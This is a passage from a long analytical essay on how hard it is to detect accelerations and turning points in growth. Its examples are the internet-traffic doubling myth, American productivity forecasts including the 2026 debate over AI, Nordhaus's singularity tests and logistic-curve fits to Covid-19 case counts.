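The market shares are guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Traffic through the exchange points had grown by a factor of 2.5 since mid-1996, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by 44.

The growth rate had fallen back to about one doubling per year before the Commerce Department published its report. Coffman and Odlyzko traced the department's figure to data that ended in 1996. Beside that figure, the report printed a count of connected computers that had risen by only 52% in the latest year counted.

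Fitting one curve to the whole table would have hidden all this. A straight line through the twelve figures gives a doubling time of eight months, which does not match the pace of traffic growth in any of the intervals. The squared term suggests a mild slowdown (−0.76 doublings per year, with an error of 0.61), but the estimate is too uncertain to count as evidence of a bend. The test therefore misses the largest change of pace in the series. The later figures are also suspiciously smooth. The ranges double almost exactly from year to year, which suggests that a rounded growth rate went into the estimates.

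### Four more years of the same claim

People kept repeating the figure until late 2000. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling every three or four months proved America would run short of fibre. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said usage had doubled every three months for five years.

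Simple arithmetic refutes this. Traffic that doubles every three months grows by a factor of 16 in a year and nearly 17 million in six years. Odlyzko calculated that if NSFNET's traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been drawing 1.5 megabits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

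Part of the confusion arose because UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, while the public took them to mean all internet traffic, as Odlyzko explained in the same 2010 discussion among network operators. The capacity claim was not far off. UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, spoke of tenfold growth, but his slides showed the network's capacity, weighted by distance, growing sevenfold in each of two years, a doubling about every 130 days. Odlyzko calculated that if capacity had grown tenfold a year, the whole national network in 1994 would have been equivalent to five miles of fast line. By the end of 2000, O'Dell himself was writing that traffic doubled yearly while capacity grew eightfold (Odlyzko, 2010, *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*).

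Supply shortages delayed the growth in capacity and may also help explain the slowdown of 1997. Engineers told Odlyzko that in a number of cases, traffic had slowed because manufacturers and local telephone companies could not supply equipment and lines fast enough. When the supplies arrived in 1997 and 1998, capacity shot up, and the myth gained credibility. An observer in 1997 who saw only the traffic figures could not have distinguished a shortage of lines from a shortage of demand, though only a shortage of lines would imply a rebound.

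Many engineers at large carriers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and some found the claim useful in arguments over budgets. Engineers at small or young companies tended to believe it because their own traffic was growing very fast; one remembered a thousandfold increase in two years. AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year until the end of 2000, when Odlyzko met its managers and convinced them that it was only doubling each year. Many of those at the meeting seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year and its market share was therefore doubling.

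By then the industry had built for the higher rate. According to Odlyzko, American companies laid enough fibre between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 to increase its total length fivefold, and better equipment increased the capacity of each fibre a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand for long-distance transmission grew about fourfold. He blames investors' mistakes in assuming an astronomical growth rate for the internet and then applying it to the whole network, of which the internet had been a tenth. The TaoSecurity blog post *Words Matter* (2003) quotes his estimate from The Economist that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary telecoms networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. These are one expert's round figures, and the 100-day claim was not the only cause of the spending.

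Coffman and Odlyzko found no sudden slowdown in traffic growth, although some analysts had concluded there was one when telecom shares crashed in 2000. Their best evidence came from Telstra, the dominant Australian carrier, whose internet traffic almost exactly doubled every year from November 1997 to November 2000.

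## Recognising that growth has sped up

The people who repeated the 100-day figure did not realise that the acceleration was already over. Economists who follow national output have often had the opposite problem, taking years to recognise that growth had sped up.

Suppose output per hour of work has grown by 1.5% a year for decades, and the rate then rises to 2.5%. The doubling time falls from 46 years to 28, a large difference over a lifetime. But output per hour is only 1% higher than it would have been after one year, and about 4% higher after four. Random ups and downs can easily produce a gap of that size, so the faster growth is hard to detect in the first few years.

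### How long a small rise stays hidden

Statisticians usually report quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Suppose these rates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently from quarter to quarter. The average of n quarters has a standard error of 3/√n. A 1-point rise in the average equals two standard errors when n is (2 × 3/1)², or 36 quarters, which takes nine years.

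In general, the wait is (z·s/d)² quarters, where s is the noise, d the rise and z the number of standard errors the observer demands:

| Noise (points) | Rise (points) | Standard errors demanded | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 81 |

If the rise in the growth rate is half as large, it takes four times as long to recognise. The Waterloo readings were easier to work with in one respect, because each error affected only one reading, whereas here each quarter's unexpected change shifts the level permanently.

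Even 36 quarters is optimistic. At that point, the measured rise has an even chance of falling short of the line, and an observer who wants an 80% chance of clearing it needs about 73 quarters. The old average is also uncertain, and if it is based on twenty years of data, the 36 quarters become 66. These estimates all assume that the observer knows when the faster growth began.

### Searching for the date

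A trend-break test compares average growth before and after some date and divides the difference by its standard error. If the observer chose the date in advance, say because a new law took effect then, the ratio will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 by chance in 5% of series with steady growth.

Usually the observer picks the date because growth looks faster after it. This raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, because each candidate date is another chance for random variation to look like a break. In a long series with no break, a search through the middle 70% of the dates finds at least one ratio beyond 1.96 about two times in five. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that the threshold must be close to 3 to bring false alarms back to 5%. For a rise of 1 point, the higher threshold roughly doubles the wait, to almost twenty years.

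The search also has to leave out both ends of the series, where one of the averages would be calculated from too few quarters. Leaving out the last 15% of a forty-year series excludes the most recent six years, where someone looking for a new acceleration most wants to search.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, ran a test of this kind on more than fifty years of American data. If growth had been steady, a break as large as the one they found would have appeared about one time in ten for businesses outside farming, and one time in a hundred with farms included. The nonfarm result therefore misses the usual 5% standard, even though few economists doubt that American productivity growth changed in those decades. Part of the reason is that the test allows for only one break, while growth slowed in the 1970s and recovered in the 1990s.

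Someone who watches a series as it comes in faces a further choice. One simple procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score. If the old rate is 1.5% and the suspected new one 2.5%, the observer adds each quarter's growth minus 2, the midpoint, and resets the score to zero whenever it turns negative. A high enough score sets off the alarm. With noise of 3 points, the results are roughly these:

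| Score that sets off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 25 years | 6 years |
| 26 | 100 years | 10 years |

No setting is both fast and reliable. An investor who can cheaply reverse a bet might accept the setting in the first row, but a government planning its pension system probably shouldn't.

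### The Industrial Revolution

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798 and David Ricardo his *Principles* in 1817. They lived through the start of the largest acceleration in economic history, and all three expected growth to end in a stationary state. Smith thought Holland was already close to it.

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that the three economists had good reasons. In the economy they knew, food, clothing, building materials and most fuel came from the land. Land was limited, so more people and more capital had to work worse soil for smaller returns, and any spurt of growth would run into that limit. The economists reasoned correctly from this limit, but on Wrigley's account, coal was removing it by supplying energy that did not have to be grown each year.

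They could hardly have corrected the theory from the numbers. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's revised estimates show British output per head growing by only about a third of a percent a year from 1780 to 1801 and half a percent from 1801 to 1831. In the 1960s, when historians believed that growth had jumped, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had put these rates at 1.1% and 1.6%. Much of the difference came from cotton, which grew very quickly but made up a smaller part of the economy than the older figures assumed.

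At half a percent a year, output per head takes 139 years to double. Nobody in 1800 had annual figures for national output. Even with them, if annual growth had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an observer would need 144 years of data before a rise in average growth from zero to half a percent was two standard errors above zero. The actual wait would be shorter, because a good harvest usually makes up for the bad one before it, so the fluctuations partly cancel.

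Even after two centuries, economic historians have not agreed on when British growth sped up. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), Crafts and Mills found no trend growth in output per head before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson put the start of productivity growth at around 1600, with a further rise after 1810. The famous decades after 1760 do not stand out as a break in either study, although Crafts and Mills did find a clear acceleration in industrial output.

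### American productivity in the 1990s

Modern economists have quarterly data and computers, and they still needed years. American labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by close to 3% a year until 1973, by about 1.5% until the mid-1990s and by about 3% again for some years after that. Edge and colleagues collected what forecasters believed at the time. The table gives their estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and a survey of professional forecasters:

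| Published early in | CBO | CEA | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The estimates fell slightly just as growth was picking up, barely moved until 1999 and then jumped. Recognising the slowdown of the 1970s had taken about as long. The CEA lowered its figure from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979.

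A simple rule reproduces most of this. Each year, the forecaster takes the gap between actual growth and the current estimate of the trend, and moves the estimate by 11.5% of that gap. If growth rises permanently by 1 percentage point, the estimate covers 11.5% of the rise after one year, 46% after five and 70% after ten. A forecaster who moved the estimate by 22% of the gap would cover half the rise in under three years instead of almost six, but would also react more to noise. At 22%, the estimate swings from 0.8% in 1997 to 3.2% in 2004, well beyond anything the professionals published.

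The rule can use only the figures that forecasters had at the time. In January 1997, official data put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%. Two years later, the 1996 figure had been revised to 2.5%. The data available through 1998 showed no acceleration, so economists who denied one were reading the data correctly. Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in how the government measured output, which also raised the growth estimates for earlier years.

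Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) studied how perceptions of the productivity trend change over time. They found that the changes come mostly from growth in later years and less from data revisions. Perfect data for 1996 would have helped people recognise that growth had sped up, but they mainly needed to see growth in 1998 and 1999.

### A model that tries to be quicker

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to detect changes in productivity growth sooner. Their regime-switching model assumes that trend growth is always either 1.3% or 2.9% and occasionally switches between the two. After each data release, the model gives the probability that trend growth is at the higher rate.

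Productivity figures alone would move that probability very slowly. Kahn and Rich report in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that annualised quarterly growth scatters by nearly 4 percentage points. With that much noise, a quarter with 5% growth is only about a third more likely in the fast state than in the slow one, so it would raise a 20% probability to 25%. Moving from 5% to 95% would take about 18 years on average.

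Kahn and Rich therefore added hourly pay and consumption. Growth theory implies that both follow the same long-run trend as productivity, but their short-run movements differ, so a change in all three at once is more convincing evidence of a new trend than a change in productivity alone. The model also separates out the effects of the business cycle. In an earlier version, *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), Kahn and Rich had found that productivity data alone were not enough to establish a change of regime. They also tried adding the stock market, which might be expected to react first, but it was too volatile to be useful.

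Kahn and Rich tested their model by feeding it the figures that economists would have had each August. In hindsight, the speed-up began in 1997. The model's estimated probability of fast growth rose distinctly with the August 1998 data, and a year later it was almost as high as in the retrospective estimate. The model thus gave a first sign after one year and a firm one after two, considerably faster than the forecasters. But Kahn and Rich designed it afterwards, knowing that growth had switched between two rates, which nobody knew in 1997.

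The model's next test came in the middle of 2005, when weak pay growth began to raise the probability that the slow state had returned. Then the government revised pay upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich described the episode as a brief "false alarm". Another revision in mid-2007 overturned that judgement. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) later reported that the model then put the start of a slowdown in 2004. A burst of productivity in 2009 made the answer uncertain again. By the summer of 2011, the probability of slow growth was about 40%, and that August's data raised it to 90%.

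The warning of a slowdown was right, and the later reading that withdrew it was a mistake. The question took three to seven years to settle, depending on which verdict one treats as settling it. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), by Kahn, Rich and a colleague, says the model detected this slowdown within about two years. The paper dates the break to 2005 and uses only each August's data, so it leaves out the mistaken reading of November 2006.

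The forecasters fared worse. They did not accept the speed-up until 2000, at least three years after it began and about halfway through the fast phase. In early 2004, they still expected growth of 2.1% to 2.6%, though according to later data the fast phase ended that year.

### The J-curve

Early gains may also be missing from the data altogether, an effect that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, pays off only after firms have retrained people, written software and reorganised their work. National accounts record the cost of that effort but mostly omit what it creates.

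Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. Five of them stop making units and spend a year redesigning the process. Output falls to 95 units a day and measured productivity falls by 5%, even though everyone is as productive as before, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. The next year the five return, the new process raises output per worker by 10%, and the firm makes 110 units a day. Measured productivity rises by about 16%, although the real improvement was 10%. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, like a J.

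The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that including intangible investment in computers and software raises American total factor productivity (output compared with labour and capital together) to 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017. The Cleveland Fed points out that a constant bias of this kind would not change the date of a speed-up. But if the bias has grown since 2005, a real return to faster growth could be missing from the data.

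We would expect heavy spending with no visible gain in the early part of a J-curve, before a boom, but also from a technology that will never repay its cost. As long as we would expect a flat line in both cases, seeing one doesn't make either more likely. The J-curve explanation can be tested only if its supporters say roughly when the upturn should come, or if someone measures the hidden investment directly.

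History suggests that the wait can be very long. The computer revolution began in the 1970s and coincided with more than twenty years of slow productivity growth, so anyone who wrote off computers in 1990 was too early. But an observer willing to wait twenty years would also wait that long for technologies that never raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) quotes a note in which Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, faced this difficulty. Slok saw no trace of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation, and he left open whether there was a "J‑curve effect for AI", in which productivity gains appear only after a delay.

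### Is a take-off visible in 2026?

Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has come, and wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had grown at a healthy pace. Fewer workers than expected had produced that output, so productivity was higher. He estimated that it grew 2.7% in 2025, almost double the 1.4% average of the past decade, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

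The official figures have moved a good deal since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes them every quarter for businesses outside farming:

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The first three rows show how unreliable early figures can be. The BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 2.8% in March, but the August release revised this down by more than a percentage point. The 3.6% figure, published on 5 November, exceeded the 3.0% that economists had expected, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026). The same release raised the annual growth figures to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, as Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* reports.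 The revised 2025 figure is lower than both Brynjolfsson's estimate and the 2024 figure.

Over a longer stretch, the speed-up looks modest. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. With quarterly noise of 3 points, the 0.7-point difference between these periods of 27 and 48 quarters is about one standard error. The new rate is also close to the BLS's average of 2.1% since 1947. The weak 2010s might need explaining as much as the years since.

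Regime-switching models are similarly inconclusive. In January 2025, the Cleveland Fed's model estimated a 41% chance of a fast-growth regime, though its estimates had been below 5% until shortly before. Most of this change came from revisions to past data, which raised productivity growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, and pay and consumption growth by somewhat more. Since such small revisions can change the probability this much, it is best not to rely heavily on its exact value.

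The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a related model to data to the end of 2025. It estimated a 57% chance of a fast-growth regime from labour productivity and a 21% chance from total factor productivity. The gap usually reflects more equipment per hour worked, and the article suggests that investment in AI is giving workers better tools without yet making the economy more efficient overall.

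It then ran the model on data ending in 1997. Much as today, both probabilities were rising, the one for labour productivity was higher, and neither was conclusive. The article presents this as a reason for cautious optimism. But the comparison was chosen because a boom followed. To judge how well a rising but inconclusive probability predicts a boom, we would also need the cases where no boom followed. The Cleveland Fed reports several early signs that turned out to be false, mostly around recessions.

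*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written by the economist Philip Luck and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against a take-off in productivity. Output has grown at nearly the same pace as in 2013–2019, while annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower. Luck thinks that firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and have been shedding the surplus, which raises output per hour only once. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth itself rose from about 3% to about 5% a year.

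The two institutions disagree about what the increase in equipment per hour worked means. The ratio can rise because firms buy more machines or because they use fewer hours of work. Luck notes that capital has grown more slowly than before the pandemic, which does not fit a surge in investment in new technology. He also finds that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, rose by 0.07% in the year to March 2026.

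His most direct evidence compares industries. If AI caused the gains, industries that use it heavily should show more of them. He tested six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none predicted where productivity accelerated or where hours fell back. Surplus staff in 2021 did predict where hours fell back. This is good evidence against a large effect of AI up to 2024, when the industry data end, but it doesn't cover 2025 or 2026, when Brynjolfsson sees the gains from AI arriving.

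The newest figures partly support both sides. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026 while hours rose by 0.1%, so the latest gain did not come from cutting hours. But over the full year, output grew by 2.3%, which is not an acceleration by the standard of the 1990s.

One can also accept the speed-up but doubt that AI caused it. The Economist's *America is experiencing a productivity miracle* (2026) says in its subtitle that AI has not yet had much to do with it. That seems the most defensible reading for now, because productivity growth has probably risen from its 2010s low, but the case that AI raised it rests mainly on timing. The cause matters for forecasts because a gain from shedding surplus staff will run out, while a gain from a spreading technology might grow. The CBO added an allowance for AI to its baseline in February 2026. Luck estimates that if the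 productivity gains prove temporary, the government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The argument over 2026 concerns about one percentage point of growth. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a far larger change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defines a singularity as a boundary that computing and AI would cross, after which economic growth would accelerate sharply and keep accelerating. He built a model of how this could happen and derived tests from it.

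The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads firms to use 1.25% more computing relative to labour, so computing's share of spending rises as its price falls. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and scarce labour holds growth back however cheap computing becomes.

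*Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25, labour is fixed, and technical progress makes capital 10% more effective every year. That progress adds 10% times capital's share of income to annual growth, which is 3 percentage points when the share is 30% and 6 when it is 60%. Growth therefore accelerates as capital's share rises, even though the rate of technical progress is constant.

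The early part of such a path looks ordinary, so Nordhaus looked for side effects as well as for growth itself:

| Indicator | Expected on the way to a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | rises | slowing |
| Wage growth | rises | slowing |
| Capital relative to output | rises | slowly falling |
| Price of capital goods | falls faster and faster | slow decline outside computing |
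| Capital's share of income | approaches 100% | rising slowly |
| Information's share of all capital | approaches 100% | rising slowly |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, with estimates of the opposite sign. The two shares are moving in the predicted direction, but at their current pace they would take about a century or more to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near.

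Using several indicators is better than watching growth alone, for the same reason that Kahn and Rich added pay and consumption. The estimate of a century is weaker because it extends today's pace in a straight line, while the theory being tested predicts that the pace will increase. The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration was well advanced when Nordhaus ran them, but much weaker evidence about how soon one might start.

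Two of the indicators are easy to update. Labour received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, so capital's share is still moving as the model requires. But wages are not, because real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity.

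## Locating the turning point by fitting an S-curve

Economists who look for a speed-up compare a recent growth rate with an older one. The same comparison can locate the turning point of an S-curve, if the observer knows that growth is logistic. The growth rate of a logistic curve is k·(1 − y/L), where k is the rate far below the ceiling L. If g is the current growth rate, rearranging gives

y/L = 1 − g/k

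The left-hand side is the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so this share also equals 1 minus the early doubling time divided by the current one. A quantity that used to double every two years and now takes two and a half has reached 1 − 2/2.5, or 20%, of its ceiling. At the turning point, the doubling time is twice its early value.

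In principle, then, an observer can work out the phase from the doubling time well before the turning point, contrary to the strongest sceptical claim in the first section. But the observer has to know that the curve is logistic and measure two growth rates accurately. A small departure from the logistic shape or a small measurement error can make the answer badly wrong.

### How measurement errors affect the ceiling

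Suppose a quantity has reached 10% of its ceiling, so that it grows at 0.9 times its early rate. An observer who measures this ratio as 0.9, give or take 0.1, has to allow for anything from 0.8, which would put the ceiling at five times the current level, to 1, which would mean there is no ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time, compared with its early value | Time until the turn, in early doubling times | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level, if g/k is uncertain by 0.1 |
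|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 | 9 to infinity |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 | 5 to infinity |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 | 2.9 to 6.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| 75% | 4 | passed | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | passed | 1 to 1.25 |

For small errors, the relative error in the estimated ceiling equals the error in g/k divided by the share of the ceiling already reached. The same error in g/k therefore makes the relative error in the ceiling five times as large at 10% of the ceiling as at 50%.

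An error of 0.1 is a realistic assumption. In the earlier example, three years of quarterly readings gave one growth rate to within about 10%. The observer now needs two growth rates, and if each is uncertain by 10%, their ratio is uncertain by about 14%. The current rate is also slightly out of date, because a rate estimated from a three-year window describes the middle of that window. If the quantity doubles every year, at that midpoint it was only about a third of its present size and further from its ceiling.

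The date of the turning point is less uncertain than the ceiling, because doubling the ceiling delays the turn by only about one doubling time. If a quantity doubles every two years and its ceiling could be either ten or twenty times the current level, the two possible dates are only a little over two years apart. But this helps only if the observer has some upper limit on the ceiling. If the data also allow a ceiling a million times the current level, the turn could be forty years away.

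### Choosing the wrong S-curve

All of these figures assume a logistic curve. The Gompertz curve has the formula

y = L·exp(−b·exp(−ct))

where b and c are constants. Its growth rate is c·ln(L/y), which falls by the same amount with every doubling of the quantity. It therefore has no steady early rate to compare with, and it turns at 1/e of the ceiling, about 37%, instead of at half.

The difference can be enormous. Imagine that the observer's quantity again rises from 100 to 3,200 in ten years, but this time its growth rate halves along the way. Curves from both families can do this:

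| Year | Logistic curve | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 245 |
| 4 | 494 | 536 |
| 6 | 1,031 | 1,057 |
| 8 | 1,953 | 1,911 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 6,206 | 18,102 |
| 30 | 6,299 | 43,054 |
| Ceiling | 6,300 | 102,400 |

During the ten years of data, the two curves never differ by more than about 10%, which is half the typical scatter of Waterloo's traffic readings. On the logistic curve, the quantity is at its turning point now and will not quite double again, while on the Gompertz curve the turning point is 18 years away and the quantity will grow by another factor of 32.

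In a 1998 article on technological forecasting, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested whether the curve that fits best is the right one. They simulated data from known curves and concluded, in a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, that measures of fit alone give "inadequate guidance for model identification". With noise like Waterloo's, the observer here would also have trouble identifying the right curve by fit alone.

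More readings would eventually separate these two curves. Sandberg and colleagues give examples in which no amount of data from before the turn would help. One is the curve from the first section that has no damping until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling. They write the growth rate as k·H(y), and in this example the damping function H is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

They plot the resulting curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and all four coincide until the quantity reaches 0.25. Even with infinitely many perfect readings up to that point, an observer could not tell whether the ceiling was 2 or 20 times the current value. Statisticians would say that the ceiling is not identifiable from the early data, meaning that those data cannot determine it even in principle.

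Even watching the turn happen may not be enough to predict the ceiling. In another of their figures, four curves agree up to a turning point at 0.5, after which the damping increases at different rates. With the slopes they chose, the ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

A population made up of different groups can easily produce abrupt damping. Sandberg and colleagues simulate an infection that spreads through two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. Two runs with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply. New technologies may behave similarly, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their purchases don't show how many other people will ever want the product.

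Fitting a logistic curve to such data will usually still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes from the assumption that damping increases linearly from the start. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

### What the fitted curves tend to look like

Even if the data really are logistic, you can learn little about the ceiling from early readings. Sandberg and colleagues show the effect of this by simulating an epidemic and refitting a logistic curve each time new cases arrive. The estimated turning point stays close to the date of the forecast and moves forward with it until the real turning point comes.

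They find the same pattern in many published forecasts, with the turning point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. If the yearly additions are still growing, the quantity has not passed its turning point, so on a logistic curve the ceiling must be at least twice the current level. Much higher ceilings fit almost equally well. A fitting procedure that favours the low end of this range will therefore put the ceiling near twice the current level.

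Theodore Modis, who argues that exponentials have no objective knee (see the second section), estimates that he has made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports that all fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling, and that the curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed". He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. This probably reduces the bias, but it relies heavily on the forecaster's judgement. One of his forecasts, of the number of American Nobel laureates, was still 18% too low ten years later.

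Modis regarded that miss as bad luck within the expected range. He and Alain Debecker had made 40,000 fits to simulated data and tabulated the typical errors. If the readings cover about half of the curve, up to the turning point, and each is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20% at 95% confidence. However, the tables apply to data that follow a logistic curve, and an observer can't be sure of having half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

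The observer also has to choose which quantity to fit. For Microsoft, Modis fitted one S-curve to quarterly revenue and another to total revenue since the company's founding, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the second, on which Microsoft's market could well have been half full in 2007. When total revenue follows a logistic curve, quarterly revenue peaks at the halfway point.

A simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, by John Cook, shows how late a fit can become reliable. Cook used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a turning point at time 0, took 16 readings at random times, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to do this a thousand times and record the range of fitted ceilings:

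| Readings from time −5 to | Level of the true curve at the end | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | the software found no solution |
| 0 | 0.50 | the software found no solution |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.18 |

With readings up to time 2, the quantity had covered 88% of the distance to its ceiling, yet at least one fit put the ceiling at 1.70. A commenter on Cook's post tried fitting 10,000 readings from the early part of the curve. This gave the growth rate to within about 5%, but the estimates of the ceiling and the date of the turn were still poor, because a higher ceiling with a later turn fits the early readings nearly as well.

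Early data are often more accurate than Cook's noise implies. His error is fixed at 0.05, which is larger than the quantity itself until it reaches 5% of its ceiling, but the error in many real measurements is proportional to the value measured. With sixteen evenly spaced readings between −5 and −2, each accurate to 5% of its own value, the standard error of 1/L, where L is the ceiling, would be about 0.9, against a true value of 1. The estimated ceiling could then easily be half the true value or ten times as high. With readings accurate to 1%, the standard error falls to about 0.2. So an observer with very good instruments could make a useful estimate of the ceiling from the first 12% of the curve, but only if they knew the curve was logistic.

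Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate in advance helps. Their true curve also had k and L equal to 1. In each of 500 runs, they took five noisy readings before the turning point and estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating. This method starts with a range of possible values, called the prior, and reweights them by how well each fits the data. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when k was unknown. When they supplied the correct k, it was 1.04, less than half as far from the true value of 1.

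This result is weaker than it looks. The prior allowed any ceiling from 0 to 2 with equal probability, so its average was already exactly 1, and guessing that average without looking at the data would have beaten both methods. The averages also leave out the scatter, which the paper gives as a standard deviation of 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If these figures describe how much the estimates varied from run to run, the typical error of a single estimate, which is all a real forecaster has, was about 0.18 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. Knowing k removed most of the bias but did not make an individual forecast more accurate.

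For data from before the turn, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that damping sets in quickly. Observers can also check a fit by repeating it on shorter stretches of the data. If a fit to the data up to last year places the turn at last year, and a fit to the data up to now places it at the present, the estimate is just moving with the end of the data. People have fitted such curves to oil production and to the abilities of AI systems, but the Covid-19 pandemic gave the method an unusually public test, with new data every day.

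### Covid-19 forecasts and what happened

In *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) fitted logistic curves to data up to 16 June 2020, when the world had about 8.04 million reported cases. They used the curves to estimate the final totals, then used a forecasting program to project the path to those totals. They forecast that active infections would peak in late October and that 14.12 million people would catch the disease in all.

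The count passed that total, 14.12 million, about a month after the data ended. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) reported 13,876,441 cases on 18 July, including 259,848 new cases in the previous 24 hours, and 14,348,858 in its 20 July report. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, new cases should have fallen almost to zero by then.

The forecast had the typical shape. Its ceiling was 1.76 times the current count, and a logistic curve with that ceiling has its turning point at 7.06 million cases, which the world had passed not long before. Part of the problem was fitting one curve to the whole world. On 20 July, Europe had 21% of all cases so far but only 7% of the new ones, while the Americas had 58% of the new ones. As Europe's first wave ended, the global growth rate fell, although the virus was still spreading quickly elsewhere. Fitting a single logistic curve makes such a fall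 look as if the world is approaching its ceiling.

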